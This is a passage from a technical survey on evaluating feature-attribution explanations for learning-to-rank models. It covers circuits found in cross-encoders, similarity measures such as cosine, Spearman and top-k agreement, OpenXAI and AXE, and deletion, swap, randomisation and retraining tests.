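- Four heads in layer 10 pass the matches to the CLS token. Head 10.1 concentrates on rare query words and head 10.10 on common ones.
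- The table of initial word vectors holds information about how rare each word is.

The evidence for the last part includes an intervention. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Lu and colleagues found that the strongest direction in the table has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF. When they edited this direction to make a word such as "computer" count as rarer, the score of a document that only repeated that word mostly rose, as they had predicted.

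They also replaced the outputs of the matching heads with their averages. The mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4, and that of documents with an extra synonym fell from −2.0 to −4.6. The two groups ended up with almost the same score, as expected if the ranker could no longer detect matches. But a ranker that had stopped working might also give every document a similar low score, so a comparison with thirteen other heads would make the result more convincing.

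The finding about document length is weaker. As a document gains irrelevant sentences, attention in the matching heads decreases in the published version of the paper but increases in the earlier version.

### How far the circuits carry over

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect transfers to new examples. The attention heads in TAS-B pass the first two tests, but their effect does not transfer when the added word moves to the front of the document.

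Vast and colleagues tested transfer more broadly with three BERT-based cross-encoders, using data from the training domain and other domains. Like Lu and colleagues, they found heads that match words between query and document. These heads connect identical tokens in the early and middle layers and tokens with related meanings in the last layers. Information about relevance gathers in the query tokens and reaches the CLS token only in the last few layers.

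But MiniLM, unlike the two larger rankers, appeared to rely on signals of non-relevance. This is hard to reconcile with a circuit that adds up matches, at least until we know more about how the two descriptions relate. Lu and colleagues traced the circuit by adding matching words, so their method was more likely to find components that reward matches than ones that penalise their absence. Some components also mattered only outside the training domain, so an analysis on MS MARCO alone would miss them.

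Heads can also have more than one role. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied five dual encoders on 118 queries where gender should not matter, with documents in male, female and neutral wording. They traced the differences in score from the initial word vectors to a few heads in the last two layers. Disabling these heads reduced the differences overall, but not for the pairs with the largest gaps between neutral and gendered wording, where the neutral word was often also in the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". The same heads carry information about both gender and matching words, so a head's effect cannot simply be assigned to either.

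Their results support the exact splits in one respect. In a dual encoder that averages its token vectors, the effect of the gendered words stayed at their own positions through all the layers, whereas in one that uses the CLS vector, it moved to the CLS token. A split over positions may therefore come close to a split over words in some averaging encoders, though the evidence covers only gendered words.

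### Turning a circuit into scores for words

Scoring words by patching them individually doesn't require the circuit. Replacing a word's initial vector with that of a filler is the same as editing the text, which any black-box explainer can do. Patching the same position in a later layer measures the effect of all the information the vector contains by then.

A better option is to write the circuit as a formula. Lu and colleagues did this in the earlier version of their paper. For each query token $i$, they took its rarity $R_i$ from the table of word vectors and a matching score $M_i$, a weighted total of the attention it gives to document tokens in the thirteen matching heads. They then fitted a linear regression to the cross-encoder's scores. In simplified form, it predicts

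$$\sum_i\bigl(\alpha_i R_i+\beta_i M_i+\gamma_i R_iM_i\bigr)$$

plus a constant. This splits exactly over query tokens, and because $M_i$ is itself a sum over document tokens, it splits over pairs as well. Suppose only the last term matters, with a coefficient of 1, and "snowfall" has a rarity of 3. If the document's "snowfall" supplies 0.6 of its matching score and "winter" 0.2, they contribute 1.8 and 0.6. The terms in $R_i$ alone are the same for every document, so they cancel in a margin.

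Lu and colleagues tested the formula on BM25's top ten results from 12 datasets, with a separate regression for each query length. The formula's predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in scores unexplained. The formula's median rank correlation was 0.76. They refitted the coefficients on 80% of the new data, so the test shows that the form of the formula transfers but not whether a single set of coefficients would.

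They also report that the formula reached 88.4% of the cross-encoder's NDCG, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because two rankers can be equally good while disagreeing about many documents. On the same lists, BM25's average NDCG (0.527) was closer to the cross-encoder's (0.510) than the formula's was (0.451), although BM25's scores agreed with the cross-encoder's far less than the formula's did.

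The missing 30% is a serious problem for a reference attribution. If a word matters through the MLPs, which the path tracing left out, an explainer that reported its contribution correctly would lose points. The formula also has no term for the two heads that spread information between query words. It measures matches by attention weights alone, so it is open to the objection that these leave out the value vectors. Its shares are exact for the formula, but the formula is a surrogate for the ranker, like LIME's linear model.

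A researcher could instead keep the real heads, fix every component outside the circuit at its baseline activation, and calculate Shapley values for the input words. This would preserve the interactions between heads and remove the need for a regression. But the values would add up to the output of the reduced network, so the rest of the full model's score would not be attributed to any word. They would also still depend on the baseline, a problem already seen with the misplaced filler word in TAS-B.

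A circuit found in a trained ranker is therefore a poor reference for whole scores, though it could be used for a narrower question, such as how much of a document's score comes from word matches. This objection doesn't apply to compiled transformers, because their builders specify the circuit in advance. For a trained ranker, integrated gradients or sampled Shapley values for the words account for the whole difference between the document's score and the baseline score, including the parts nobody has traced.

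## Comparing an explanation with the reference

To score an explanation, a researcher compares it with the reference attribution, where each is a list with one number per feature. The choice among common similarity measures can change which of two explanations counts as closer to the reference. The score expected by chance also differs between measures, so 0.75 can be excellent on one and no better than chance on another.

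### From two lists to one score

The comparison takes six steps:

1. Align the lists, so that both describe the same target from the same baseline and on the same scale. If LIME worked with standardised features, for example, one divides each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation to get a slope in the original units.
2. Decide whether signs count. If they don't, take absolute values in both lists.
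3. Choose a measure, ideally before seeing any results.
4. Compute it separately for each document. Averaging the attributions first would hide errors, since an explainer that gave a feature 1 too much on one document and 1 too little on the next would look perfect.
5. Average the results over the documents of each query, and then over the queries.
6. Report how much the results vary, and the score of random attributions that went through the same steps.

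### Five measures of agreement

With $e$ for the explanation, $r$ for the reference and $M$ for the number of features, these are the usual measures:

| Measure | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | $\sqrt{\sum_j (e_j-r_j)^2}$ | The order of the features |
| Cosine similarity | $\sum_j e_jr_j \,/\, (\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert)$ | The overall scale |
| Spearman's correlation | $1-6\sum_j d_j^2\,/\,\bigl(M(M^2-1)\bigr)$ | The sizes of the attributions |
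| Top-$k$ agreement | Share of the $k$ largest features that the lists have in common | Sizes, signs, order within the top $k$ and everything below it |
| Area under the top-$k$ curve | Top-$k$ agreement averaged over $k$ | Sizes and signs |

In Spearman's formula, $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s ranks in the two lists, and the formula holds only when there are no ties. The correlation gives a swap between the two least important features the same weight as a swap between the top two. Overlap AUC is a version of the last measure, and rank-biased overlap is related to it. The AUC that Rahnama and Bütepage used for trees is instead the chance that a feature from the reference's top five gets a higher value in the explanation than a feature from outside it.

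Rank measures suit the way people read explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 21 considered the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and 24 thought the values from different explainers were not directly comparable, since LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns Shapley values. This difference in scale is a good reason to use ranks when comparing LIME with SHAP, but a weaker one when comparing either with a reference, because the first step should put the two lists on the same scale.

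### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose the reference is (3.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1). Explanation E1 is (2.9, 0.9, 1.0, 0.2) and explanation E2 is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

| Measure | E1 | E2 | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.2 | 2.78 | E1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 0.94 | E1 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.8 | 1 | E2 |
| Top-2 agreement | 0.5 | 1 | E2 |
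| Area under the top-$k$ curve | 0.875 | 1 | E2 |

E1 scores worse than E2 on the rank measures because it swaps features 2 and 3, whose reference values are almost equal. E2 has the right order, but its value for feature 1 is only a third larger than its value for feature 2, when it should be three times as large. Scale explains only part of E2's error, since E2 is still 1.14 from the reference after multiplication by the best possible factor, about 5.6.

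If these are contributions, E1 is clearly the better explanation. Its values add up to 5.0, the same total as the reference's, while E2's add up to 1.0 and leave most of the score unexplained. E2 is better only for someone who will see the features in order without their values. A study of contributions should therefore report the Euclidean distance, or cosine similarity if the scales cannot be matched, and add a top-$k$ measure if people will mostly look at the top features.

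Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, gives a similar example that contains mistakes. The reference is (0.32, 0.2, 0.42), and the explanations are (0.21, 0.1, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.3, 0.12). He gives the second explanation's distance from the reference as 0.28, but it is 0.33. He then states that the second explanation is better by both Euclidean and cosine similarity, although his own cosines are 0.99 for the first and 0.81 for the second. He may have read the distances as similarities and taken the larger number as better. The first explanation scores better on all three of his measures, so the example does not show a disagreement between them.

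His general point is still right, and an earlier experiment supports it. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues scored explanations of logistic regression on 20 datasets, local permutation importance had the highest average Spearman correlation, at 0.55, compared with 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for KernelSHAP. LIME, however, came first on both cosine and Euclidean similarity. Two of their tables swap the labels of those two measures, but this doesn't change the result.

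### What random attributions would score

If an explanation ranks the features at random, the expected top-$k$ agreement is $k/M$. For the top five features, that is 0.11 with 46 features and 0.05 with 100. Averaged over every $k$ from 1 to $M$, the expected agreement is $(M+1)/(2M)$, or slightly more than half. An agreement of 0.5 is therefore well above chance for the top five of 46 features, but no better than chance when averaged over every $k$.

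A row of scores for random attributions also lets readers check what a study calculated. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) say that *OpenXAI*, their benchmark for explainers on tabular data, uses all possible values of $k$ for the area under the curve. On a credit dataset with 23 features, random attributions should then score 0.52, but they scored 0.149. Averaging over only the top quarter of the features, $k=1$ to 6, would give 0.152. The same rule comes within 0.005 of the random scores on three of their other datasets, so the benchmark probably averages over only the top quarter.

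The cosine similarity expected by chance depends on the signs of the values. Random lists of positive and negative numbers have an average cosine of about 0, but two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. In the example above, an explanation that gave all four features the same value would have a cosine of 0.76 with the reference, which makes E2's 0.94 less impressive. An explanation of all zeros would be 3.29 from the reference, only slightly further than E2.

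### Ties among zero scores

Many reference attributions contain a lot of zeros, especially those from decision paths and dead ReLU regions. The standard treatment gives tied features the average of the ranks they occupy. If $t$ of the $M$ features are tied at zero in the reference, an explanation that orders all the others perfectly but gives those $t$ small unequal values has a correlation of

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{t^3-t}{M^3-M}}.$$

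This formula gives the limit of about 0.5 for the depth-4 tree that Rahnama and Bütepage tested, and the limit applies even if the values for the unused features are as small as 0.001.

Breaking ties by column order, as some sorting code does, causes worse errors. Suppose that, out of ten features, only 1 and 2 have nonzero scores in the reference and only 3 and 4 do in the explanation, so the two lists share no important feature. If ties follow column order, features 5 to 10 get the same ranks in both lists, and the Spearman correlation is 0.90. With average ranks it is −0.25. Explainers that select features also produce many zeros, so this error would inflate their scores.

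Top-$k$ agreement has a related problem when $k$ is larger than the number of non-zero features in the reference, because arbitrary zero features fill the remaining places. Setting $k$ to the number of non-zero features in each reference avoids this. Leaving the zeros out of the comparison would too, but then an explainer's score would not drop when it assigned importance to features that the ranker never used.

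Features with attributions close to zero cause a similar problem. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues warn that a rank measure can be sensitive to many unimportant features, since their order varies randomly. They conclude that this did not affect their results, because at least one explainer usually had an average correlation above 0.4 on each dataset. But an explainer can average 0.4 even if the unimportant features limit the highest attainable correlation to 0.5. A better check is to repeat the comparison with a measure that depends on the sizes of the attributions, so that small errors on unimportant features have little effect.

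### Averaging over documents and queries

Suppose one query has 100 candidate documents and an average agreement of 0.8, and another has 10 candidates and an average of 0.2. The average over all 110 documents is about 0.75, while the average of the two query averages is 0.5. Averaging by query is usually better, because a person who searches sees one query's results at a time, and researchers average NDCG by query too.

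The documents for one query are also not independent observations, because they share the query's features and often have similar scores for similar reasons. If agreement were nearly the same for all the documents of a query, a standard error that treated Rahnama and Bütepage's 1,963 documents from 156 queries as independent would be about three and a half times too small. Resampling whole queries gives a more accurate standard error. When comparing two explainers, one should take the difference between their scores on each document and then average the differences, since some documents are harder for every method to explain.

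The standard error shows how precisely a study has measured an explainer's average score, but not how much the score varies between inputs. On OpenXAI's credit dataset, SHAP has an average rank correlation of 0.291 with a standard error of 0.01. With 1,000 inputs, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, so for many inputs the correlation must be close to zero or negative. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also found that, with the same model and dataset, an explainer could agree closely with the reference for some inputs and not at all for others. They suggest that explainers need a criterion for when they cannot provide an explanation. Reporting quartiles, or the share of documents on which an explainer does no better than random, would reveal such failures. Studies should also state how many documents they dropped because the correlation was undefined.

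### OpenXAI's fixed reference

For logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues use the model's coefficients as the reference for every input. These are some of their results on the credit dataset:

| Explainer | Spearman's correlation | Top-$k$ agreement, area |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.205 |
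| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.149 |

Such results mostly show which explainers return slopes, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as showing how the benchmark can identify the limitations of explainers. The gradient of a logistic regression's probability is the model's list of coefficients multiplied by one positive number, so the gradient was guaranteed a perfect score. Integrated gradients would normally return contributions, but the benchmark's settings switched off the multiplication by the change in each feature, so it returned an average slope. SHAP and gradient times input both estimate contributions. Their scores were nearly identical, as one would expect if both measured the same contributions from a baseline of zero.

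Akhavan Rahnama objects that coefficients explain the whole model and not its output for one input, and he prefers the terms $w_jx_j$.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) develops this objection and adds a second, about rank measures. It proposes three principles for measures of explanation quality. A measure should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes, or when the model changes, and it should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

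Comparing explanations with fixed coefficients breaks the first principle because every input has the same right answer. For the second principle, Rawal and colleagues consider a linear model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3). Any explanation with two positive values, the first larger than the second, gets a perfect score on all the rank and sign measures in OpenXAI, and would still get one if the coefficients were (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) or (0.02, 0.01). They call this absurd, since the first feature is 99 times as important as the second in one of these models and almost equal to it in another.

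### What remains of the objection for references computed per document

The first part of the objection does not apply to references that change with the document, such as the sub-scores of an additive ranker, the model terms that Carmichael and Scheirer used, or contributions along a path from a baseline.

A fixed reference can be correct. The feature that would move the score fastest is the same for every document in a linear ranker, and for all documents within one region in a ReLU ranker. A measure that required different answers in these cases would be wrong. OpenXAI's reference is a problem because the benchmark uses slopes to grade explainers that estimate contributions.

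The second part does apply, because a rank measure discards sizes however carefully someone computed the reference. Changing the measure fixes this. The explanation (0.9, 0.1) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the coefficients (0.99, 0.01) but only 0.78 with (0.99, 0.98). Cosine similarity still gives (0.02, 0.01) and (0.2, 0.1) the same score, but Euclidean distance separates them.

Rawal and colleagues accept that comparing an explanation with coefficients satisfies their third principle. Comparing it with Shapley values does not, because Shapley values depend on the ranker's scores for unrealistic mixtures of a document and its baseline.

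### How AXE works

The alternative that Rawal and colleagues propose, AXE, needs no reference attribution. They start from the idea that a good explanation helps people predict what the model will do, so the features it ranks highest should be good predictors of the model's output. For each input, AXE

1. takes the $n$ features with the largest absolute values in the explanation,
2. finds the $k$ entries in the dataset that are closest to the input on those features alone,
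3. predicts the model's output for the input from its outputs for those neighbours, and
4. checks whether the prediction is right.

The score is the share of inputs for which the prediction is right. Researchers can repeat the calculation for every $n$ and take the area under the curve. As printed, the algorithm does not exclude the input from its own neighbours. The input should be excluded, because otherwise nearly every explanation could score perfectly with $k=1$.

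To illustrate the method, Rawal and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is positive and ignores feature 2. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). If an explanation for the input (2, 2) names feature 1, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the output is always 1. If it names feature 2, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where the outputs are mixed, and the explanation scores about 0.5.

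Rawal and colleagues' main test uses ten models manipulated with other researchers' methods to deceive LIME or SHAP. On real data, these models decide by a protected characteristic such as race or gender, but the explainers name a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues constructed explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and others a harmless one. For all ten models, AXE gave higher scores to the explanations that named the protected feature, 0.96 to 1.00 against 0.68 to 0.77 for the others. Two other measures, related to deletion tests, perturb features and record the change in the output. One scored the correct explanations higher for seven models, and the other did so for three.

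AXE resists this attack because it never runs the model on artificial inputs. But the test is easy in another way, because each model depends on a single feature for real data, and an explanation that names that feature makes the model's output easy to predict. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well AXE would grade two reasonable explanations of a model that uses fifty features.

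Rawal and colleagues also applied AXE to OpenXAI's explainers on four datasets and two kinds of model, with similar results for $k$ of 1, 3, 5 and 9. They report that none of the older measures reliably separated random explanations from the rest. In OpenXAI's credit results, for example, random attributions scored 0.046 and SHAP 0.029 on the share of top features that hold the same place in both lists. But this can happen when slopes serve as the reference for contributions, and matching the reference to the explainer would be a more direct solution than abandoning references.

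### What AXE does not measure

Because AXE uses absolute values, an explanation with every sign reversed gets the same score as the original. AXE also ignores how far apart the values are, so explanations of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) get the same score for any model. It therefore shares part of the weakness that Rawal and colleagues criticise in rank measures. In the earlier comparison, E2 would do at least as well as E1 if feature 2 were a better predictor than feature 3.

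AXE has its own chance level, which depends on how balanced the model's outputs are. Rawal and colleagues put it at about 0.5, but if a model outputs 0 for 90% of inputs, predicting from a large number of randomly chosen neighbours would be right about 90% of the time.

AXE is also hard to apply to rankers because it expects outputs of 0 or 1. The output could be whether a document reaches the top ten, or the vote among neighbours could be replaced with their average score. With the average, a query feature could do well by predicting the general level of the scores, even if it has no effect on their order. Restricting the neighbours to documents for the same query would prevent this but might leave only a few dozen to choose from.

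The most important omission concerns correlated features. Suppose a ranker uses only the title's BM25 score, which is almost always the same as the body's. An explanation that names the body would lead to nearly the same neighbours, and get nearly the same AXE score, as one that names the title. Both features predict the ranker's output, but changing the body's score would not affect the output.

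## Testing whether the reference shows what the model uses

A feature can predict a ranker's output without affecting it. For example, the BM25 score of a document's body can predict the output of a ranker that uses only the title's BM25 score. Researchers therefore test whether a reference attribution picks out the features a ranker uses by changing the features, the weights or the training data and recording what happens to the ranking. But "uses" has several meanings, and a correct reference can fail any of these tests for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

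### Three meanings of "uses"

Suppose a ranker scores a page by the better of its title match and its body match, $F=\max(x_1,x_2)$, and both matches are perfect, so the page is (1, 1) and scores 1. With a baseline of zero, there are at least three ways to measure how much each match counts:

| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the score fall if this feature alone becomes 0? | 0 | 0 |
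| How high is the score if the other feature becomes 0? | 1 | 1 |
| What is the feature's Shapley value? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either match is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. Setting both to 0 removes the whole score, so the top row does not show that the ranker ignores them. Only the Shapley values add up to the score, but they would fail a test that deletes one feature at a time.

The attributions also differ when the two features are not exactly tied. For the page (1, 0.9), setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.1, and setting $x_2$ to 0 does not change it. The Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45, while integrated gradients from zero give $x_1$ all the credit because it is the larger feature along the whole line.

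### True to the model or true to the data

As with the additive rankers with correlated features, two rankers can give every real document the same score but have different feature contributions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every real document, the rankers $x_1$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ score all real documents the same, but only the second uses $x_2$. Their scores differ only on artificial documents such as (1, 0), which scores 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

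Researchers disagree about whether an attribution should reflect this difference. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, set out the dispute in terms of two ways to define the payoff in a Shapley value:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The observational version averages the output over data in which the features in $S$ have the given values, so knowing one feature gives information about the others. The interventional version sets those features and leaves the rest as they were, which breaks the correlations. SHAPR estimates the observational values, which split the credit equally in both rankers. KernelSHAP with an independent background estimates the interventional values, which follow each ranker's weights.

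With weaker correlation, the observational values shift only part of the credit. For example, Chen and colleagues use $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), where each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If features 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8, the observational values are (1, 2.4, 2.6). The interventional values are (1, 2, 3) regardless of the correlation.

Critics of the observational version object that it can credit a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index is not an input, but it gets a non-zero observational value because it correlates with the inputs. Critics of the interventional version object that it runs the model on impossible data points.

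Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and give an example for each side. In the first, loan applicants reduce their predicted risk of default by setting features to the average, in the order an explanation recommends. The interventional order reduced the risk much faster. This follows from the definition for their logistic regression, where a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in log odds from setting it to its mean.

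In the other example, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. But when they fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the interventional values were spread over those genes too. Someone interested in the data can therefore change the model and keep the interventional values.

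*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the question a source of controversy, and lists several papers on the opposite side from where Chen and colleagues place them. The choice is clearer for a reference attribution. Observational values depend only on the ranker's outputs for real documents and on the correlations in the data, so knowing the weights adds nothing to them. A reference derived from the weights is useful only to people who want to know about the model, and tests of it have to use interventions.

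### Swapping one feature between two documents

One simple intervention is to exchange a single feature's values between two documents for the same query and see how the margin changes. In the linear ranker with weights 2, 1 and 0.5, document A scores 2.7 and B scores 3.0, a margin of −0.3. If they exchange feature 1, A scores 3.5 and B scores 2.2, and the margin becomes 1.3. Half of the drop in the margin gives the feature's share:

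$$\text{share}_f=\tfrac12\,(\text{margin before}-\text{margin after}).$$

Here it is (−0.3 − 1.3)/2 = −0.8, which is the share that the weights give. The formula is exact for any additive ranker.

The swap test can also expose a faulty reference. In the two-unit ReLU network, subtracting B's exact contributions from A's gave $x_1$ a share of 1.4 and $x_2$ a share of 0.3. Swapping $x_1$ gives a share of 0.7, and swapping $x_2$ changes nothing, because both documents have the same $x_2$.

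When features interact, half of the drop is the average of the effect of changing the feature before all the others and the effect of changing it after them. If features interact only in pairs, this average equals the Shapley value, with one document as the baseline for the other. The swap therefore handles $\max(x_1,x_2)$ better than deletion does. Swapping either feature between (1, 1) and (0, 0) reduces the margin from 1 to 0, which gives each feature a share of 0.5. But if a ranker multiplies three yes-or-no features, swapping any one of them between (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) also gives it a share of 0.5, while its Shapley value is a third.

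A reference fails the test if swapping a feature with a large share hardly moves the margin, or moves it the wrong way. A sound reference can also fail because three or more features interact, or because the swap creates an impossible document, such as one with a high BM25 score for the title but no query words in it. Swapping such features together avoids this, but tests only their combined share. A query feature always passes with a share of zero, even if it sets the weights of other features.

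*Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models* also uses margins, but to choose a small set of features that can reproduce a ranking. For each candidate feature, its search calculates the margin of each pair with only the chosen features present and multiplies it by the difference in rank. The margin can show that a feature makes a pair's order more secure even when the order does not change.

### Deleting features and keeping them

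The same paper defines two tests for a set of features $E$ that an explanation selects from the full set $N$. With $\pi$ for the original order and $\pi_S$ for the order when the ranker receives only the features in $S$,

$$\text{validity}=\tau(\pi_E,\pi),\qquad \text{completeness}=-\tau(\pi_{N\setminus E},\pi).$$

Validity is high if the selected features are enough to rebuild the order, and completeness is high if the order is lost without them. The researchers tested sets of five features on MQ2008, which has 46. The table shows some of the results for RankNet, a neural ranker trained on pairs of documents. The right-hand column is completeness without its minus sign, so lower is better.

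| How the five features were chosen | Tau with only these five | Tau with the other 41 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.237 | 0.718 |
| KernelSHAP on the top document | 0.381 | 0.517 |
| Greedy search | 0.287 | 0.369 |
| Greedy search that skips securely ordered pairs | 0.616 | 0.623 |

The five features in the bottom row rebuild the order about as well as the other 41. They have the best validity in the table, but only the random set has worse completeness. The researchers attribute such conflicts to correlated features. If two features carry the same information, either one is enough to rebuild the order, so both must be deleted to destroy it.

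They also say that all their greedy methods beat KernelSHAP on validity, but ordinary greedy search does not beat it for RankNet. An exhaustive search found sets of three features with an average validity of 0.86. Some of that is probably luck, because the search picked the best of 15,180 sets separately for each query. For a list of 18 documents, for example, the best of 15,180 random orders would have a tau of about 0.65. The true chance level is lower, because different sets of features give related orders.

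A reference fails the deletion test if removing its top features doesn't change the order. The reference may be wrong, or another feature may have kept the order the same, as in the example with two perfect matches. A reference fails the keeping test if its top features alone can't reproduce the order, but that can also happen because the ranker was never trained on documents with 41 features blanked out.

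The result also depends on the replacement value. If a deleted feature is replaced with its average, deleting one that already has its average value changes nothing, however heavily the ranker weights it. Akhavan Rahnama adds that there is no agreed threshold for how large a change should be, and that the typical size varies greatly between models and datasets.

### The LambdaMART study

Rahnama and colleagues used several tests of this kind on LambdaMART. They took 100 queries from each of three datasets and explained between 462 and 3,479 documents per dataset. Besides comparing attributions with decision paths, they replaced the most important 10% to 50% of a document's features with averages and measured the score, then did the same with the least important features. They also call these measures validity and completeness, but their measures track one document's score instead of the order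 of the documents.

They also measured infidelity, the squared error in predicting how much the score changes when the top 20% of features become average. These explainers came first, where LPI is local permutation importance:

| Measure | MQ2008 | Web10K | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with decision paths | KernelSHAP | LPI | LPI |
| Replacing important features | LPI | LPI | LPI |
| Replacing unimportant features | KernelSHAP | LPI | LIME |
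| Infidelity | EXS, rank-based | LIRME | EXS, rank-based |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that no explainer was consistently faithful across the measures and datasets. The explainers also disagreed with each other, and most pairs had a Kendall's tau between 0.3 and 0.6.

Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the measures. LPI or KernelSHAP came first in eight of the nine comparisons that do not involve infidelity. The printed formula for infidelity looks wrong, because it multiplies the attributions by the features of the altered document instead of by the change in the features. For example, if a linear ranker has weights (2, 1) and the document changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1), the score falls by 2, but the printed formula gives a fall of 1 even when the attributions are the correct weights.

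Rank-based EXS had the best infidelity score on MQ2008 but did hardly better than chance at identifying unimportant features in that dataset. Replacing the features it ranked lowest left a total of 127 on the study's scale, compared with 124 for random features.

The other two replacement measures have a problem with signs. Rahnama and colleagues describe them as measuring changes in the score, but the results make sense only if they measure the remaining score. Random attributions got nearly the same result on both measures (124 and 119 on MQ2008), as one would expect if both measure the score left after replacing random features. A low remaining score after replacing important features counts as good. But the researchers ranked features by absolute value, so the top-ranked feature may lower the score. If a document's contributions are −3 and +1, a correct explanation ranks the −3 first,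 and replacing that feature raises the score.

LPI also had an advantage because it calculates importance by replacing features, much as the measures do. Its good results may partly reflect this similarity.

### Randomising the weights

Another test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the attribution changes. If it stays the same, the attribution cannot have depended much on what the network learned. Akhavan Rahnama describes two versions from a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, one that randomises the layers successively and one that randomises a single layer at a time.

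For a reference derived from the weights, passing this test is weak evidence. Randomizing the weights changes the effective weights almost by definition, and it would also change the output of a faulty formula applied to the same matrices. The test can catch gross errors, such as code that loads the wrong network.

Failing the randomisation test is more interesting than passing it, but a correct reference can also fail. Suppose a linear ranker receives the page's length in words, say 5,000, along with match scores below 1. Measured from a baseline of zero, length will contribute the most to the score for almost any weights. The reference therefore looks the same before and after the weights are randomised, and it is correct both times because length dominates both scores.

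The comparison should use signed values, because absolute values can hide a change completely. For example, reversing the sign of every weight in the output layer reverses every ranking but leaves the absolute contributions unchanged.

Akhavan Rahnama objects that a network may still work after randomisation, in which case its explanations should not change much. He cites research showing that networks can learn from random or corrupted labels, but that research concerns training on bad labels, while this test randomises the weights after training. Researchers can check whether the network still works by computing Kendall's tau between its rankings before and after randomisation. A value near zero means that the network no longer ranks as it did originally.

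### Retraining on the selected features

Blanking out features produces documents unlike those the ranker was trained on. To avoid this, researchers can train a new ranker on only the features that rank highest in the reference, or on all the other features.

Lyu, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?*, show how little such a test can reveal when features are redundant. They did not evaluate explainers. Instead, they trained neural rankers that learned which features to select while learning to rank. One method, G-L2X, picks the same features for every document, while TabNet, which has its own architecture, can pick different ones for each. These are the NDCG scores for the top ten results, with the number of features in brackets:

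| Dataset | Ordinary network | G-L2X | TabNet | No features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2008 | 0.802 (46) | 0.791 (4) | 0.782 (7) | – |
| Web30K | 0.477 (136) | 0.444 (13) | 0.492 (8) | 0.221 |
| Yahoo | 0.769 (699) | 0.740 (6) | 0.777 (6) | 0.578 |

The right-hand column comes from another method, which failed and selected no features. As a baseline, it shows that a ranker with no information scores 0.578 on Yahoo. Lyu and colleagues report that G-L2X reaches over 95% of the ordinary network's performance on Yahoo and over 93% on Web30K. Measured from the no-feature score instead of from zero, these figures fall to about 85% and 87%, which still indicates a lot of redundancy.

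The small number of features TabNet selects needs more cautious interpretation. TabNet processes all the features before selecting some, so its selection can carry information about the features it leaves out. When Lyu and colleagues gave trained models only a limited set of features at test time, TabNet could no longer maintain its performance.

Retraining therefore shows which features are useful for the task, and the original ranker may have used others. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the ranker computes $x_1$, a wrong reference that lists $x_2$ would pass, because a new ranker trained on $x_2$ would perform just as well. The correct reference would fail a test that removes $x_1$ and retrains, because performance would not drop. A correct reference can also fail if the original ranker relies heavily on a feature that makes its results worse, because a new ranker trained on that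 feature might perform badly.

### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama calls this kind of uncertainty the blame problem. When an explanation does badly, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model. He finds the problem in deletion tests, noise tests, planted data, randomisation and comparisons with human judgement. He also points out that a retrained model may not represent the original. He makes an exception only for references taken from interpretable models.

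One of his examples is a network that classifies a photograph of a bird. LIME highlights the bird's body, but the network still predicts a bird after someone blanks out those pixels. He argues that this result would wrongly discredit LIME, because the network has given a bad answer for the altered picture. But the example doesn't show that the network is to blame. The network may have been using the background all along, in which case LIME was wrong, or the outline of the blanked-out area may have revealed the bird's shape.

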